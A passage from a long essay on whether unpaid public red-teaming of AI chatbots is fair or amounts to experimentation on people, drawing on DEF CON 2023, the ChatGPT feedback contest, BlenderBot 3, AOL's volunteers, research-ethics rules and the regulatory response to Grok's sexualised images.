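Outsiders struggle to test closed models independently because the models run on their developers' computers. At DEF CON in 2023, the developers helped write the challenges, Google supplied the laptops and NVIDIA supplied the prizes. If the organisers had refused to keep the models anonymous, they might have had none to test. Outsiders will probably keep accepting such terms until the law protects people who test without permission.

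Publication is easier to achieve, as the OLMo event showed. But Singh and colleagues warn that compulsory disclosure could lead some organisations to test less often or set themselves easier tests. That is a reason to let outsiders set the tests, since they have less to lose from a bad result.

Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) found that Britain and the United States mentioned outside researchers' access only in non-binding policies. The European Union's AI Act required red-teaming but did not set minimum conditions for it. President Biden's 2023 order required developers of the riskiest models to share their safety test results with the government, but the next administration rescinded it. None of these measures allowed a volunteer who found a fault to compel the developer to fix it.

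It isn't obvious what developers should have to do under such a power. They can rarely patch a model the way they patch ordinary software, and a fix can cause new problems, as Google's clumsy correction for bias in Gemini did. One of Singh and colleagues' interviewees suggested that a developer shouldn't start training its next model until it has dealt appropriately with what red-teamers found in the last one. Requiring developers to respond publicly to each serious finding, even if only to say that no fix exists yet, would be milder and easier to enforce.

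These safeguards would deal with the complaint about publicity. Companies would still benefit from free work, so defenders of public testing also have to show that volunteering can be fair even when a company benefits from it.

### Juries and Wikipedia

Hardly anyone considers jury service unfair, even though it is compulsory, sometimes distressing, and unpaid or barely paid. Most people accept it partly because selection by lot spreads the burden and neither party to the case controls the question or the verdict. The verdict also takes effect. The 2023 DEF CON contest compares badly with this. The companies under test helped to frame the questions, and the report did not say which of the eight companies' models had failed.

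Organisers of public testing might borrow random selection from jury service, but not compulsion, since testing chatbots is hardly a civic duty on a par with giving someone a fair trial. DEF CON drew people who could get to Las Vegas and stand in a queue, and even with more than 200 sponsored students, the participants were not much like the general public. An organiser could instead invite a random sample of users for a day and cover their costs.

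Wikipedia's editors are volunteers in the full sense because they choose what to work on, a nonprofit runs the site, and the licence lets anyone copy the text. Companies make money from the text, including AI developers that train models on it, but the editors aren't those companies' unpaid staff, because everyone else can use it on the same terms. The open data from DEF CON is also available to everyone, so rivals, critics and academics can still study the conversations if a company uses them to improve its model.

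Wikipedia editors can also correct mistakes themselves, while someone who finds a fault in a closed model can only report it and hope the developer fixes it. The OLMo event came closer to Wikipedia, because the model was open and participants could see its public description change in response to their work.

The comparison gives much less support to the feedback button in a commercial chatbot. Users do not choose the report categories or decide how their reports are used, and the developer keeps the results, so nobody else can learn from them.

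## The case that unpaid testing exploits people

To exploit someone is to take unfair advantage of them, and many philosophers think this can happen in a deal that both sides accept and gain from. Critics can therefore call unpaid testing exploitation without showing that anyone was forced to test or came away worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) gives the example of a hiker lost in the desert who pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. She gains from the deal because the water may save her life, but the seller still takes advantage of her by charging more than a fair price.

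The charge against AI developers has the same structure. They receive reports of harmful output that they might otherwise have to buy, while the people who supply the reports get free use of a chatbot and perhaps some acknowledgement. Whether that is unfair depends on what makes a deal unfair, which philosophers have long debated.

### An unfair price

The hiker's case is a problem for the idea that a deal is unfair when one side takes most of the gain. If she values her life at a million dollars, she gets 99.9 per cent of the gain, so by that standard she is exploiting the man who sold her the water. The same problem arises with chatbots, because a student who gets a term's help with her essays and clicks thumbs-down once has probably gained more from the exchange than the developer has.

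The philosopher Alan Wertheimer proposed a different test in 1996, in which a fair price is what the goods would fetch in a hypothetical competitive market where neither side is under undue pressure or knows more than the other. The water seller fails this test because he is the only seller for miles and his customer is dying.

Developers do quite well on this test. Nobody needs a chatbot as desperately as the hiker needs water, several companies offer free ones, and the going rate for a thumbs-down rating is zero. But the market for feedback is quite unlike Wertheimer's hypothetical one. Developers know what they do with users' reports and roughly what paid workers would charge for similar ones, while most users know neither and some don't realise they are supplying anything.

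Even a fully informed user would struggle to decide how much to charge for a report, because one report is worth almost nothing, while a million are worth a lot. Economists in the early twentieth century held that employers exploit workers by paying them less than the value added by the last worker hired. By that measure users are not exploited, since the developer learns nothing from the ten-thousandth report of the same fault. If fair payment is instead an equal share of the reports' total value, every user is owed something, though it may be only a few cents.

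Another objection is that people can be treated badly even in a competitive market. In *Reassessing the Exploitation Charge*, Kuyumcuoğlu notes that the philosopher Ruth Sample finds Wertheimer's test conservative for this reason. If plenty of people in poor countries are willing to read disturbing text for $2 an hour, a competitive market might settle on $2, and many critics of the AI industry would object to exactly that outcome.

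### Power, respect and the rules of the game

Other accounts of exploitation are not only about price. Nicholas Vrousalis defines exploitation as a way of getting rich through domination, in which one person does what another wants because of the other's power over them. This definition fits unpaid testing better when the developer controls something the tester depends on, such as a researcher's access to a model. It doesn't fit someone trying a free demo, because they can close the page.

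Wood (1995) argues in *Exploitation* that exploiting someone means using them by taking advantage of a vulnerability, which we think shameful to do and degrading to suffer. In Sample's account, exploitation involves failing to respect people, by neglecting what they need to live well, profiting from an injustice done to them, or trading in something about them that should not be for sale.

Profiting from injustice is the part most relevant to AI testing. A developer that relies on testers from marginalised groups to recognise insults benefits from a skill they should never have had to learn. That alone doesn't make the developer an exploiter. The philosopher Matt Zwolinski points out that a builder who charges the normal price to rebuild a house destroyed by arson profits from an injustice without exploiting the owner. A developer that pays these testers properly can make the same defence,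 but one that uses their expertise for free can't.

On structural accounts, the fault lies in the rules everyone operates under. Gabriel Wollner argues that a structure exploits people when someone in a certain position can maximise revenue only by taking unfair advantage of others. If one developer gets its testing free while a rival pays, the rival has higher costs and may have to stop paying or fall behind, even if its managers would rather pay. If the industry works this way, it is a mistake to blame individual developers, and the remedy has to be a rule that binds all of them.

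Benjamin Ferguson thinks unfair deals are so common that unfairness alone can't make a deal exploitative. He adds that the exploiter must believe, or ought to have believed, that gaining from the deal wrongs the other person. Developers can hardly deny knowing that unpaid testing saves money, since Meta's researchers gave the cost of crowdworkers as a reason for releasing BlenderBot 3 to the public. But the researchers could have known that free help is cheaper without believing that it wrongs the helpers, and they may sincerely have thought the exchange was fair to users.

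### Can a free demo be worse than no demo?

A developer has no duty to release a demo of its chatbot, and few people would feel wronged if it didn't. Suppose it does release one, and collects feedback from adults who know roughly what the chatbot is and enjoy trying it. It is hard to see how this could be morally worse than releasing nothing.

Philosophers call the principle behind this thought the nonworseness claim. It holds that if A has a right not to deal with B, and a deal would benefit both, have B's consent and harm no one else, then making the deal cannot be worse than not making it. The blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians observes that we condemn people who exploit the vulnerable but excuse ourselves for ignoring them, even though being ignored is often worse for them.

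A defender of the nonworseness claim would approve of a free demo that met all of the claim's conditions, but real demos often fail to meet one. A user who doesn't know she is testing hasn't consented to test. A user who is more upset than entertained by the chatbot hasn't benefited. And a chatbot that repeats antisemitic tropes may harm people who have never used it. So a developer that relies on the claim has to warn users honestly and keep the damage to outsiders small, in addition to making the demo optional.

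Most philosophers who write about exploitation doubt the claim that exploiting people is no worse than neglecting them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Some accept it, but conclude that neglect is worse than we thought. That conclusion makes sense for disaster victims who need clean water, but it makes little sense for unpaid testers, because leaving someone without a chatbot isn't a serious form of neglect.

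Critics of free demos have a stronger argument if they say that being free to refuse a deal doesn't entitle someone to set whatever terms they like once they enter it. A restaurant owner doesn't have to hire a waiter, but if she does, she can't justify a miserable wage by saying that she might have hired nobody. The defender will reply that the waiter took the job because it was better than nothing. That is true, but the critic is comparing the job with a decently paid one.

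The disagreement then depends partly on what developers would do if they had to offer better terms. Wertheimer saw that forbidding an exploitative price can help the weaker party if the stronger one would rather accept a fair price than lose the deal, but not if the stronger one would refuse the deal. Developers who threaten to stop testing in public also argue that public use is the best way to learn how their systems fail. If they believe that, they have a strong reason to continue even if they have to offer better terms.

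None of this shows that governments should ban unpaid demos. *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*, an article about sweatshops, argues that we should sometimes allow wrongdoing to do more good. Someone could likewise think that a developer treats its testers unfairly but still want the demo to stay online, because users like it and a ban would take it away from them.

*Exploitation's Grounding Problem* argues that the weaker party's consent is valid in many standard cases of exploitation, so if valid consent makes a deal permissible, those cases are not wrong at all. In AI testing, that reasoning would clear a developer whose users read and understood a frank warning, but not one whose users didn't know their conversations were useful to anybody.

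### Is it work?

The arguments so far assume that testers supply something like labour. Writers on digital media have defended that assumption since 2000, when the theorist Tiziana Terranova published an influential article on free labour. According to the summary in *America Online volunteers* (Postigo, 2009), she argued that as people spend more of their social lives and leisure online, companies can draw value even from their chatting and playing. Terranova thought that people know their contributions are valuable and choose to give them away, and she saw both enjoyment and exploitation in this.

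In their 2019 book *Ghost Work*, Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri described the undervalued and mostly hidden human work that keeps supposedly automatic websites and apps running. These workers are paid, though often badly. In *Data Work and its Layers of (In)visibility*, Williams and Miceli (2023) extend the complaint to people who are paid nothing, such as ChatGPT users who click the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. They argue that this feedback saves companies millions by replacing checks that paid workers would otherwise do. They want companies to treat it as labour by telling users how it helps, letting them opt in or out, and giving them a chance to seek fair pay.

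Louisa Bartolo, Dominique Carlon and Noah Giansiracusa make a similar case in *We need a better way to find AI’s dangerous flaws*, published in Fast Company Middle East. When people post a chatbot's vile or ridiculous answers on social media, the developer can see what to fix. The three academics call these posts "free labor" and think companies should pay for public red-teaming. They don't object to volunteers working for a nonprofit such as Wikipedia.

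One objection is that most of this isn't labour. People use chatbots for fun, out of curiosity or for homework, and the developer happens to learn from it. A supermarket also learns from its customers' purchases, but shopping isn't a job. Gail Williams, who ran an early online community called the Well, asked of people who helped to run such communities whether their help was labour or "part of why people become customers" (Salon, 1999).

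Enjoying an activity doesn't settle whether it is work, because many people enjoy their jobs. Postigo cites an economist's puzzle about people who could earn $1,000 an hour but prefer to spend their time restoring an old car. Restoring a car is work when a mechanic does it for a customer and leisure when the owner does it in their free time, even if both enjoy it equally. The difference lies in whose purposes the activity serves and who controls it. Three imaginary users illustrate how much this matters for testing.

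Suppose a man spends an evening goading a chatbot into swearing at him. He would do it whether or not the developer was watching, he decides what to try, and he stops when he gets bored. The developer may learn something from him, but he has given up nothing he wanted to keep. It is hard to call this exploitation, except in Terranova's broad sense, in which nearly everyone online is doing free labour.

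A woman who asks a chatbot for a recipe, gets a racial slur and reports it isn't playing, but she has hardly worked either. If the report takes her 30 seconds, her time is worth about 12 cents at $15 an hour. At that rate, all 2,272 inappropriate-message flags in the BlenderBot 3 data would come to only about 19 hours, or $284. The wrong is that she had to read the slur, and paying her 12 cents wouldn't address that. Her complaint is about exposure and consent, and treating it as one about wages makes it look trivial.

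Suppose someone spends a weekend testing how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice to people with eating disorders. She writes 200 prompts, records the answers, sorts them by severity and sends the developer a ten-page report. A contract tester would be paid for much the same work, and 16 hours at $15 an hour would come to $240. If she did the testing as research she meant to publish, or to warn other patients, she might reasonably regard the developer as just another reader. The exploitation charge is stronger if the developer asked for the report, set the criteria and kept the benefits, as OpenAI did when it launched ChatGPT.

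### The ChatGPT feedback contest

From 30 November to 31 December 2022, adult users in most countries could enter a contest by reporting harmful or untruthful answers through ChatGPT's feedback form. The official rules, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Feedback Contest* (2022), offered up to twenty prizes of $500 each, for a maximum of $10,000. Winners received credits for using OpenAI's models through its programming interface. They could not exchange the credits for money, but they had to pay any income tax on the prize.

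Three OpenAI employees judged the entries on three equally weighted criteria: harms that could arise in ordinary use, feedback that was new or that improved OpenAI's understanding, and ideas for gathering feedback from more kinds of people. The contest best suited the person with the ten-page report. The man who goaded the chatbot into swearing would probably have scored badly. The woman who came across a slur by accident had the right kind of example, but would have needed to say something new about it.

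Sam Altman announced on 5 December that ChatGPT had passed a million users. Divided among a million people, the contest's $10,000 comes to one cent each. That comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, since most users never entered the contest. A better one would use the number of entrants and the time they spent, but the rules include neither. The table below therefore uses three guesses for the number of entrants and assumes that each spent half an hour. For wages, it uses two figures from Williams and Miceli, who report that American contractors earned $15 an hour for work on ChatGPT, and that workers in Kenya earned less than $2 an hour for similar work that included sorting descriptions of child abuse and torture.

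| Share of a million users who enter | Entrants | Hours of work | Wages at $15 an hour | Wages at $2 an hour | Prize value per hour worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 500 | $7,500 | $1,000 | $20 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 5,000 | $75,000 | $10,000 | $2 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 50,000 | $750,000 | $100,000 | $0.20 |

The contest's credits were worth more per hour on average than the American contractors' wage if fewer than about 1,330 people entered, and about as much as the Kenyan workers earned if 10,000 did. So the contest was not necessarily cheap for OpenAI, though the credits presumably cost it less than their face value.

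The savings in the lower rows are also probably too high. A sensible manager would not pay for 5,000 hours of undirected testing in which hundreds of people reported the same invented fact. Contract testers would have followed a plan and needed fewer hours to test the same things. On the other hand, the savings are based on wages and leave out the fees charged by the firms that hire such workers.

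An average is a poor guide for entrants because at most twenty of them could win anything, however good the other reports were. Entrants also could not work out beforehand whether the contest was worth their time, because their odds depended on how many others entered. That ignorance counts against the contest on Wertheimer's test, although everybody who enters a prize draw accepts similar uncertainty.

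The other terms were more one-sided than the prizes. Every entrant, whether or not they won, gave OpenAI a worldwide, permanent and irrevocable right to use the entry for its business without paying. This is more reasonable than it sounds, because OpenAI needed some such right to act on the reports and the licence was non-exclusive. Entrants could therefore still publish their findings, which many paid testers cannot do.

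The release of claims is harder to defend. Entrants gave up, for themselves and their relatives and heirs, any claim against OpenAI arising from the contest, "including, but not limited to any death, injury, loss of enjoyment", and any claim to additional compensation. Such terms are common in competitions, but most competitions don't ask people to report harmful material. An entrant who looked for such material at OpenAI's invitation and was badly affected by it would have signed away her claim for the chance of $500 in credits, though a court might not enforce the release.

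Vrousalis would find little to object to, since OpenAI had no power over people who could ignore the contest. Sample might object to the release, which protected OpenAI from the entrants' claims without protecting the entrants from harm. But it is not obvious what vulnerability OpenAI was using, since most entrants were presumably curious people with spare time.

### AOL's community leaders

America Online (AOL), once the largest American internet provider, relied on volunteers more than any AI developer has. Postigo writes that 14,000 volunteers, some of them children, ran its chat rooms and message boards, enforced its rules and helped its customers. Their duties included reporting offensive behaviour and software bugs, and many bought a program with their own money to make reporting easier.

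At first, most AOL volunteers were happy with the arrangement. AOL charged for access by the hour and credited volunteers with two hours online for each hour they gave. One volunteer put typical bills at $300 to $500 a month, so the credits were valuable. Volunteers could also design parts of the service, and some hoped the work would lead to a job.

In 1996 AOL began charging a flat $19.95 a month, and the volunteers' reward shrank to a free account. For someone working the minimum of four hours a week, that was worth about $1.15 an hour, when the federal minimum wage was around $5. AOL also took away their design tools and supervised them more closely. When it proposed to charge some of them $5 a month for access, a volunteer named Williams organised a strike. AOL later dismissed him, he told InternetNews (*AOL Volunteers Sue For Back Wages*).

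Former AOL volunteers complained to the Department of Labor and in 1999 sued for back pay. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Aol Case*, their evidence was that community leaders had completed three months of training, filed timecards, worked minimum hours and written a report on every shift. The department closed its investigation in 2001 without reaching a conclusion. About 2,000 volunteers joined the lawsuit, which AOL moved to settle in 2009, reportedly for $15 million (Columbia Journalism Review, *AOL Settled with Unpaid “Volunteers” for $15 Million*, 2011). An equal split would have given each volunteer $7,500 before legal fees. Because the case never came to trial, no court decided whether they had been employees.

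Postigo concludes that AOL's relationship with its volunteers broke down less over money than over control of the work and the loss of other rewards. People who felt like members of a community in 1995 felt like unpaid staff a few years later, though their tasks were similar. One volunteer belonged to a group that included many teachers who helped children with homework. He didn't ask for wages, but wanted AOL to give part of the profits from the group's work to educational charities.

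This is a problem for the view that pay alone decides whether volunteers have been exploited. It is equally a problem for developers who point to their testers' enthusiasm, since AOL's volunteers were also enthusiastic until the company changed the terms. Vrousalis's account fits the volunteers' later position well, because AOL could close a critic's volunteer account without much explanation, and Postigo reports that it often did so shortly after the person had spoken out.

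### What American law says

The main federal law on pay is the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938. Under the Department of Labor's standard guidance on the Act, "employees may not volunteer services to for-profit private sector employers" (reproduced in a legal complaint by the campaign group Cause of Action, 2014). This rule does not cover most testers, because it applies only to employees.

People can legally be employees even if they call themselves volunteers. In *Tony and Susan Alamo Foundation v. Secretary of Labor* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court considered about 300 people who staffed a religious foundation's petrol stations, shops and farms in return for food, clothing and shelter. They insisted that they were volunteers and protested against being paid. The court unanimously held that they were employees because they depended on and expected these benefits, which were wages in another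 form. It added that low wages would give the foundation an unfair advantage over its competitors, which is close to the structural argument about developers who pay for testing and rivals who don't.

The court also repeated its 1947 ruling that the law does not cover someone who works without expecting pay and "solely for his personal purpose or pleasure", even if another person profits. That excludes the man goading his chatbot, almost certainly the woman who reports a slur, and probably the weekend researcher. Nobody trained the researcher, set her hours or threatened to dismiss her, and the AOL volunteers' lawyer told CJR that this kind of regimentation made his clients employees.

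Other claims by unpaid contributors have failed in court. Bloggers who had written for the Huffington Post for free sued for a share of the $315 million that AOL paid for the site in 2011, and a federal judge dismissed their case the next year (Common Dreams, 2012). A volunteer who received souvenirs and passes for working at a week-long baseball festival also lost his claim to the minimum wage, although the law firm Mintz (2014) notes that the court did not rule that he was properly classed as a volunteer.

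A developer would take a bigger legal risk if it ran a standing group of unpaid testers with training, shifts and reports to file. Training and supervision might well protect testers from the worst material, but they also make a volunteer look more like an employee, so a cautious lawyer could advise the developer not to provide them.

### What Reddit's moderators are worth

Reddit still depends on volunteers to moderate its thousands of discussion forums. Li, Hecht and Chancellor (2022), in *Measuring the Monetary Value of Online Volunteer Work*, estimated what this work is worth. They obtained private logs of more than 800,000 actions by over 900 human moderators on 126 forums, and used the gaps between actions to estimate how long each one took. Extrapolating to Reddit's 21,522 active moderators, they estimated that together these volunteers worked 466 hours a day in 2020. At $20 an hour,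 the median rate American freelance moderators asked for, that work was worth $3.4 million a year, or 2.8 per cent of Reddit's 2019 revenue.

The total depends heavily on the wage. It falls to $1 million at the $6 median for moderators in the Philippines and rises to $4.4 million at the American average of $26. The total is also a minimum, because the logs leave out messages to users and discussions among moderators. *The Gray Area* (2026) still cites it as a minimum.

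Splitting $3.4 million equally would give each active moderator about $158 a year, but some moderators do far more work than others. In the sample, the median moderator spent ten seconds a day on recorded tasks, while the busiest tenth did 68 per cent of the work and spent between 3 and 40 minutes a day. Public testing may well be similar, with many people clicking once and a few doing almost as much work as a job would require. If so, paying everyone the same amount would send most of the money to people who had done almost nothing.

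Li and colleagues suggest applying their method to other unpaid work, including users' feedback on the output of AI models. The method would measure what it would cost to replace the volunteers, which can be very different from what their work earns for the company. A single report of a serious fault might take a minute to write but save a developer from a scandal.

They also suggest that governments could tax companies according to how much volunteer work they use. For AI feedback, this would make the developer pay for the combined value of the reports without sending people absurdly small payments, such as 12 cents for reporting a slur. The people who made the reports would get nothing directly from the tax.

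## The case that public release is an experiment on people

Critics also object that a developer who releases a chatbot to find out how it misbehaves is experimenting on the people who use it, and paying users for their reports would not answer this objection. When Meta launched BlenderBot 3, Shuster and colleagues openly wrote that the demo showcased their research but was "also part of the research". A university psychologist would normally need an ethics board's approval to have thousands of strangers talk to a machine that might insult them and then study the transcripts. Critics ask why a company should be able to do this without such approval.

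In *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Linnet Taylor calls generative AI "an extreme case of unregulated experimentation-as-innovation". Taylor argues that years of unfinished software have made people used to being test populations, and that current rules hold them responsible for using AI safely even though they are the subjects of someone else's experiment.

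### What an ethics board would ask

American research ethics draws heavily on the Belmont Report, which a national commission completed in 1979 and the US health department publishes online as *Read the Belmont Report*. The commission wrote it partly in response to abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers watched syphilis progress in poor Black men and withheld effective treatment. The report sets out three principles.

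Respect for persons means letting people decide for themselves and protecting those who cannot fully do so. In practice it requires informed consent, which the commission divided into information, comprehension and voluntariness.

Beneficence means avoiding harm, maximizing likely benefits and minimizing likely harms. The commission cited the physiologist Claude Bernard's rule that one should not injure one person whatever the benefit to others, but did not apply it strictly. It gave special weight to risks to the subjects, and accepted that benefits to other people could sometimes justify those risks if researchers protected the subjects' rights. A strict reading of Bernard's rule would undermine much of the developers' case for learning from early users.

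Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who benefits. In the nineteenth century, poor patients on hospital wards served as research subjects while private patients got most of the improved care. The commission warned researchers against choosing people because they are easy to find or manipulate. Users of a free chatbot are easy to find, but many will also use the improved version, so they have less reason to complain of injustice than the ward patients did.

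In American universities, committees called institutional review boards apply these principles. A board considering BlenderBot 3 would probably have asked whether paid testers could find the same faults, why the study needed every willing adult in the United States, what would make Meta stop, and whom an upset user could contact. It might well then have approved the demo, because federal rules treat a risk as minimal if the expected harm or discomfort is no greater than people ordinarily encounter in daily life, and people often encounter rude strangers online. Research standards are therefore less restrictive of demos than some critics suppose, and would mainly require the developer to have a plan and to justify the number of people involved.

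### Why the rules miss chatbots

The Common Rule, the main federal regulation on human subjects (eCFR, *Protection of Human Subjects*), covers research that the government conducts, funds or otherwise regulates. It usually doesn't cover a company that pays for its own demo.

The definitions are also hard to apply. Research is a "systematic investigation", including testing and evaluation, designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. BlenderBot 3 fits that quite well, since Meta published its findings and data. Testing fits less well when a developer only wants to repair its own product. A human subject is someone about whom a researcher obtains information. *ESR* (2021) reports that boards such as Stanford's do not count a study of an algorithm as research on human subjects. On that reading, Meta was studying the chatbot, not the people talking to it. This may be a correct reading of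 the regulation, but the chatbot's insults hurt people just as much whether or not they are the subject of the study.

In a footnote, the Belmont commission declined to make policy on "social experimentation" and recommended that a later body address the problem.

The European Union has gone further for some systems. *LLMs beyond the lab* (Mollen, 2025) describes rules in the EU's AI Act for testing high-risk AI in real conditions outside special regulatory schemes. Testers must get informed consent, protect vulnerable people, and register a plan that states the test's aims and duration. But an entertainment chatbot would not normally count as high-risk.

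Mollen also points out that uneven rules encourage evasion. If a university needs consent to collect certain data but a company doesn't, the company can collect the data and academics can then use it.

### Engineering as a social experiment

In their 1983 textbook *Ethics in Engineering*, Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger described engineering as social experimentation, because nobody can know everything a new technology will do until people use it. They proposed informed consent as the test of whether such an experiment is acceptable.

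In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, van de Poel (2015) shares their starting point but thinks the test is unworkable. Engineers often cannot identify everyone a technology will affect. Even if they could, requiring each person's consent would let one person veto a technology that benefited millions. The information people would need may also not exist yet. Martin and Schinzinger suggested that a representative group could consent on behalf of people like themselves, but they left it unclear whether the group had to be unanimous. Van de Poel doubts that consent by a majority would still be informed consent.

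Van de Poel's alternative is to introduce a technology gradually and watch what happens, which is much what OpenAI means by iterative deployment. His reason is that people can still change a technology while it is new but do not yet know its effects, and by the time they do, it may be too entrenched to change. But he attaches sixteen conditions, which he adapted from three codes of research ethics. The table groups them by principle and applies them to BlenderBot 3.

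| Principle | Van de Poel's conditions | How BlenderBot 3 did |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | Use other reasonable ways of learning the risks first; monitor the risks while protecting privacy; be able and willing to adapt or stop; contain risks; scale up deliberately; stay flexible and avoid locking society into the technology; do not weaken society's ability to cope with surprises | Fairly well, though Meta went from a limited trial to a nationwide demo |
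| Doing good | Have reason to expect social benefits; make clear who is responsible for what | Well: one company ran it and shared the data |
| Respect for autonomy | Inform the subjects; get approval from democratically legitimate bodies; let subjects influence the experiment; let them withdraw | Partly: users had a warning and could leave, but no public body had to approve the demo |
| Justice | Exclude, protect or particularly benefit vulnerable people; share hazards and benefits fairly; make harm reversible or compensate for it | Poorly for outsiders, whom an adults-only rule and a warning to users did little to protect |

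Democratic approval is the most demanding condition, and few consumer products would meet it. Van de Poel treats each condition as a duty that stronger moral reasons can outweigh, so a release that fails one may still be justified. Meta could reasonably have argued that an occasionally rude chatbot was too minor to put before a legislature. That argument would be much harder to make for software that lets millions of people alter photographs of one another.

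Some philosophers object to treating the release of a technology as an experiment. According to *Editors' Overview*, an introduction to a collection on the subject, Sven Ove Hansson wants to keep experiments distinct from ordinary observation, and Peter Kroes argues that scientific control loses its usual meaning in society at large. Others whom Mollen cites think the word "experiment" is now used too broadly to explain anything. They have a point, because if every new toaster is an experiment, calling a chatbot one is not much of a criticism. But manufacturers do not usually sell toasters to learn how they injure people. A developer that releases a chatbot partly to collect its failures is using people's bad experiences as part of its method. The comparison with research is fair in that case, even if it is too loose for technology in general.

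### What a click agrees to

If someone opens a demo like BlenderBot 3, reads that it is for research and may say untrue or offensive things, and clicks to continue, have they given informed consent?

She knows the purpose and the general kind of risk, which is more than many research subjects once knew, but she does not know how likely the risk is. Raters later found 0.59 per cent of messages in BlenderBot 3's standard conversations inappropriate, which allows a rough estimate. If such messages were scattered at random, a conversation with twelve messages would have about a 7 per cent chance of containing at least one. They probably came in clusters, which would make the true chance lower. Meta could not have given her that figure on the first day, but its launch announcement did include the flag rate from the earlier trial. A developer could put such a number in the warning and update it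 every month.

She also cannot foresee what the offensive remark will be. "Offensive statements" might mean swearing or a joke about the illness that killed her brother. Untrue statements are worse in one respect, because she may not recognise them even after being warned that some answers are false.

The Belmont commission saw that ordinary disclosure standards were inadequate for research, where even experts do not fully know what will happen. It suggested disclosing what a "reasonable volunteer" would need to know to decide whether to take part, given that the procedure is not for her own care and that perhaps nobody fully understands it. This standard helps developers, since people can agree to an unknown risk if they know it is unknown. A frank developer would warn users that it has not seen everything the chatbot can produce and wants to use their conversations to find out, and would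 list the worst things found so far.

She may not take any of this in. The commission noted that people choose badly when researchers hurry them, and suggested that researchers sometimes test whether subjects have understood. A demo could check her understanding with two short questions before letting her in. A developer may dislike this because it would put some people off, but anyone who leaves on learning what the demo involves would not have been a willing subject.

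She can easily leave a free demo, so the developer's case is strong here. It gets weaker as the chatbot becomes harder to avoid. Mollen asks how someone can meaningfully opt out of an AI system being tested at work or in a government office, and how people can withdraw their data afterwards. The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, criticises an experiment at Koko, an online service people use for emotional support, not out of curiosity about a new chatbot. By the center's account, people who had come to exchange messages with another human received help from AI, as part of a study they did not know about and could not opt out of.

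Age limits depend on reliable checks. If a demo only asks users to confirm that they are over 18, a twelve-year-old can simply say yes. Stronger checks can also fail. Ofcom, the British online safety regulator, reports in *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) that users who had not proved their age could, in certain circumstances, reach pornography behind the age gate on X, formerly Twitter. X fixed the fault when Ofcom raised it. Strict checks may also require adults to identify themselves before talking to a chatbot about something private. A tick-box is probably enough for a chatbot that is sometimes rude, but it is plainly inadequate for one that makes sexual images.

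Meta also asked users to promise not to provoke the offensive replies it hoped to learn about. It had some excuse for this. Researchers who want to know what a chatbot does to ordinary users learn less from people who are trying to trick it, and the rule may spare some users unpleasant material. But Meta expected people to break the promise. Shuster and colleagues describe methods, developed before the launch, for giving less weight to feedback from users who behaved suspiciously.

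Consent is difficult because the woman cannot tell what she has promised. If she reads that the chatbot has repeated antisemitic tropes and asks it about Jews to check, she may be provoking it or doing what a good tester would do. If its answer is vile, the rule makes that look like her fault. An ethics board would hardly accept a study that relied on its subjects to misbehave. It would tell the researchers either to permit provocation and prepare people for what might follow, or to leave those conversations out of the data.

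### People who never clicked anything

Even a good warning reaches only users. Suppose a chatbot tells someone that a named local teacher has a conviction for assault. The warning helps the teacher somewhat, because a user who has read it is less likely to believe the claim. But the teacher has not agreed to the risk, may never hear of the claim, and gets nothing from the demo. Mollen notes that researchers cannot compensate people they have harmed if they cannot identify them.

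The harm can be far worse when the system makes pictures. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into X, could give it a photograph of a real person and ask for changes in a few words. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that people used it to undress children and put them in sexualised positions, and cites a count of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. Computer Weekly reports that the research group AI Forensics studied posts mentioning Grok from the week after Christmas and found that 53 per cent of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81 per cent of those showed people who presented as women.

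The users who typed these requests got what they wanted, but the people in the photographs had not consented to anything. They needed a system that refused the requests, and a clearer warning to users would not have helped them.

xAI did not present the feature as a study, so this is not a pure case of public testing. It is still a useful check on the argument that developers must release a system to learn how it fails. Nobody needed a public trial to discover that some people would use an image editor to undress strangers. Vergnolle argues that the safeguards "were removed, or never built" for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. According to internal documents that Vergnolle cites, Grok's safety team consisted of two or three people for most of 2025. One estimate put its users at 83.5 million a month by the end of that year.

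Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January 2026 after the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that combats child abuse imagery, said that Grok had produced sexualised images of adults and children. PoliticsHome reported that Musk replied that Britain wanted to suppress free speech. Three days later, Ofcom (2026) welcomed X's statement that it had taken measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people.

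SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026) reports that Ofcom set out to establish, among other things, whether X had updated its risk assessment before making significant changes. A review board would have asked much the same question before the launch. As of its 14 October update, Ofcom had not decided whether X had broken the law. The one fault it had reported was the gap in X's age gate, which was not directly related to the reports about Grok. It had also set aside X's duties on content harmful to children, without making a finding, to concentrate on illegal material. According to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*, Ofcom says the law limits what it can do about chatbots that are not part of a social network.

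European law already required X to assess the risks of its service every year. Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports mentioned Grok, and that one classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". The duty to assess risks did little good while X could decide which products to assess. The European Commission was still investigating in early December 2026, when an EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect. Vergnolle wonders whether Europe needed a new law or just had to enforce the old one.

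### Whether it is worse to look

The best answer to the charge of experimentation comes from the American bioethicist Michelle Meyer. Companies, doctors and governments constantly make changes without knowing what will happen. The law requires drugs and medical devices to be tested on small groups first, but no such rule exists, or could feasibly exist, for nearly everything else. Meyer therefore argues in *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* (2015) that responsible innovators should test continually.

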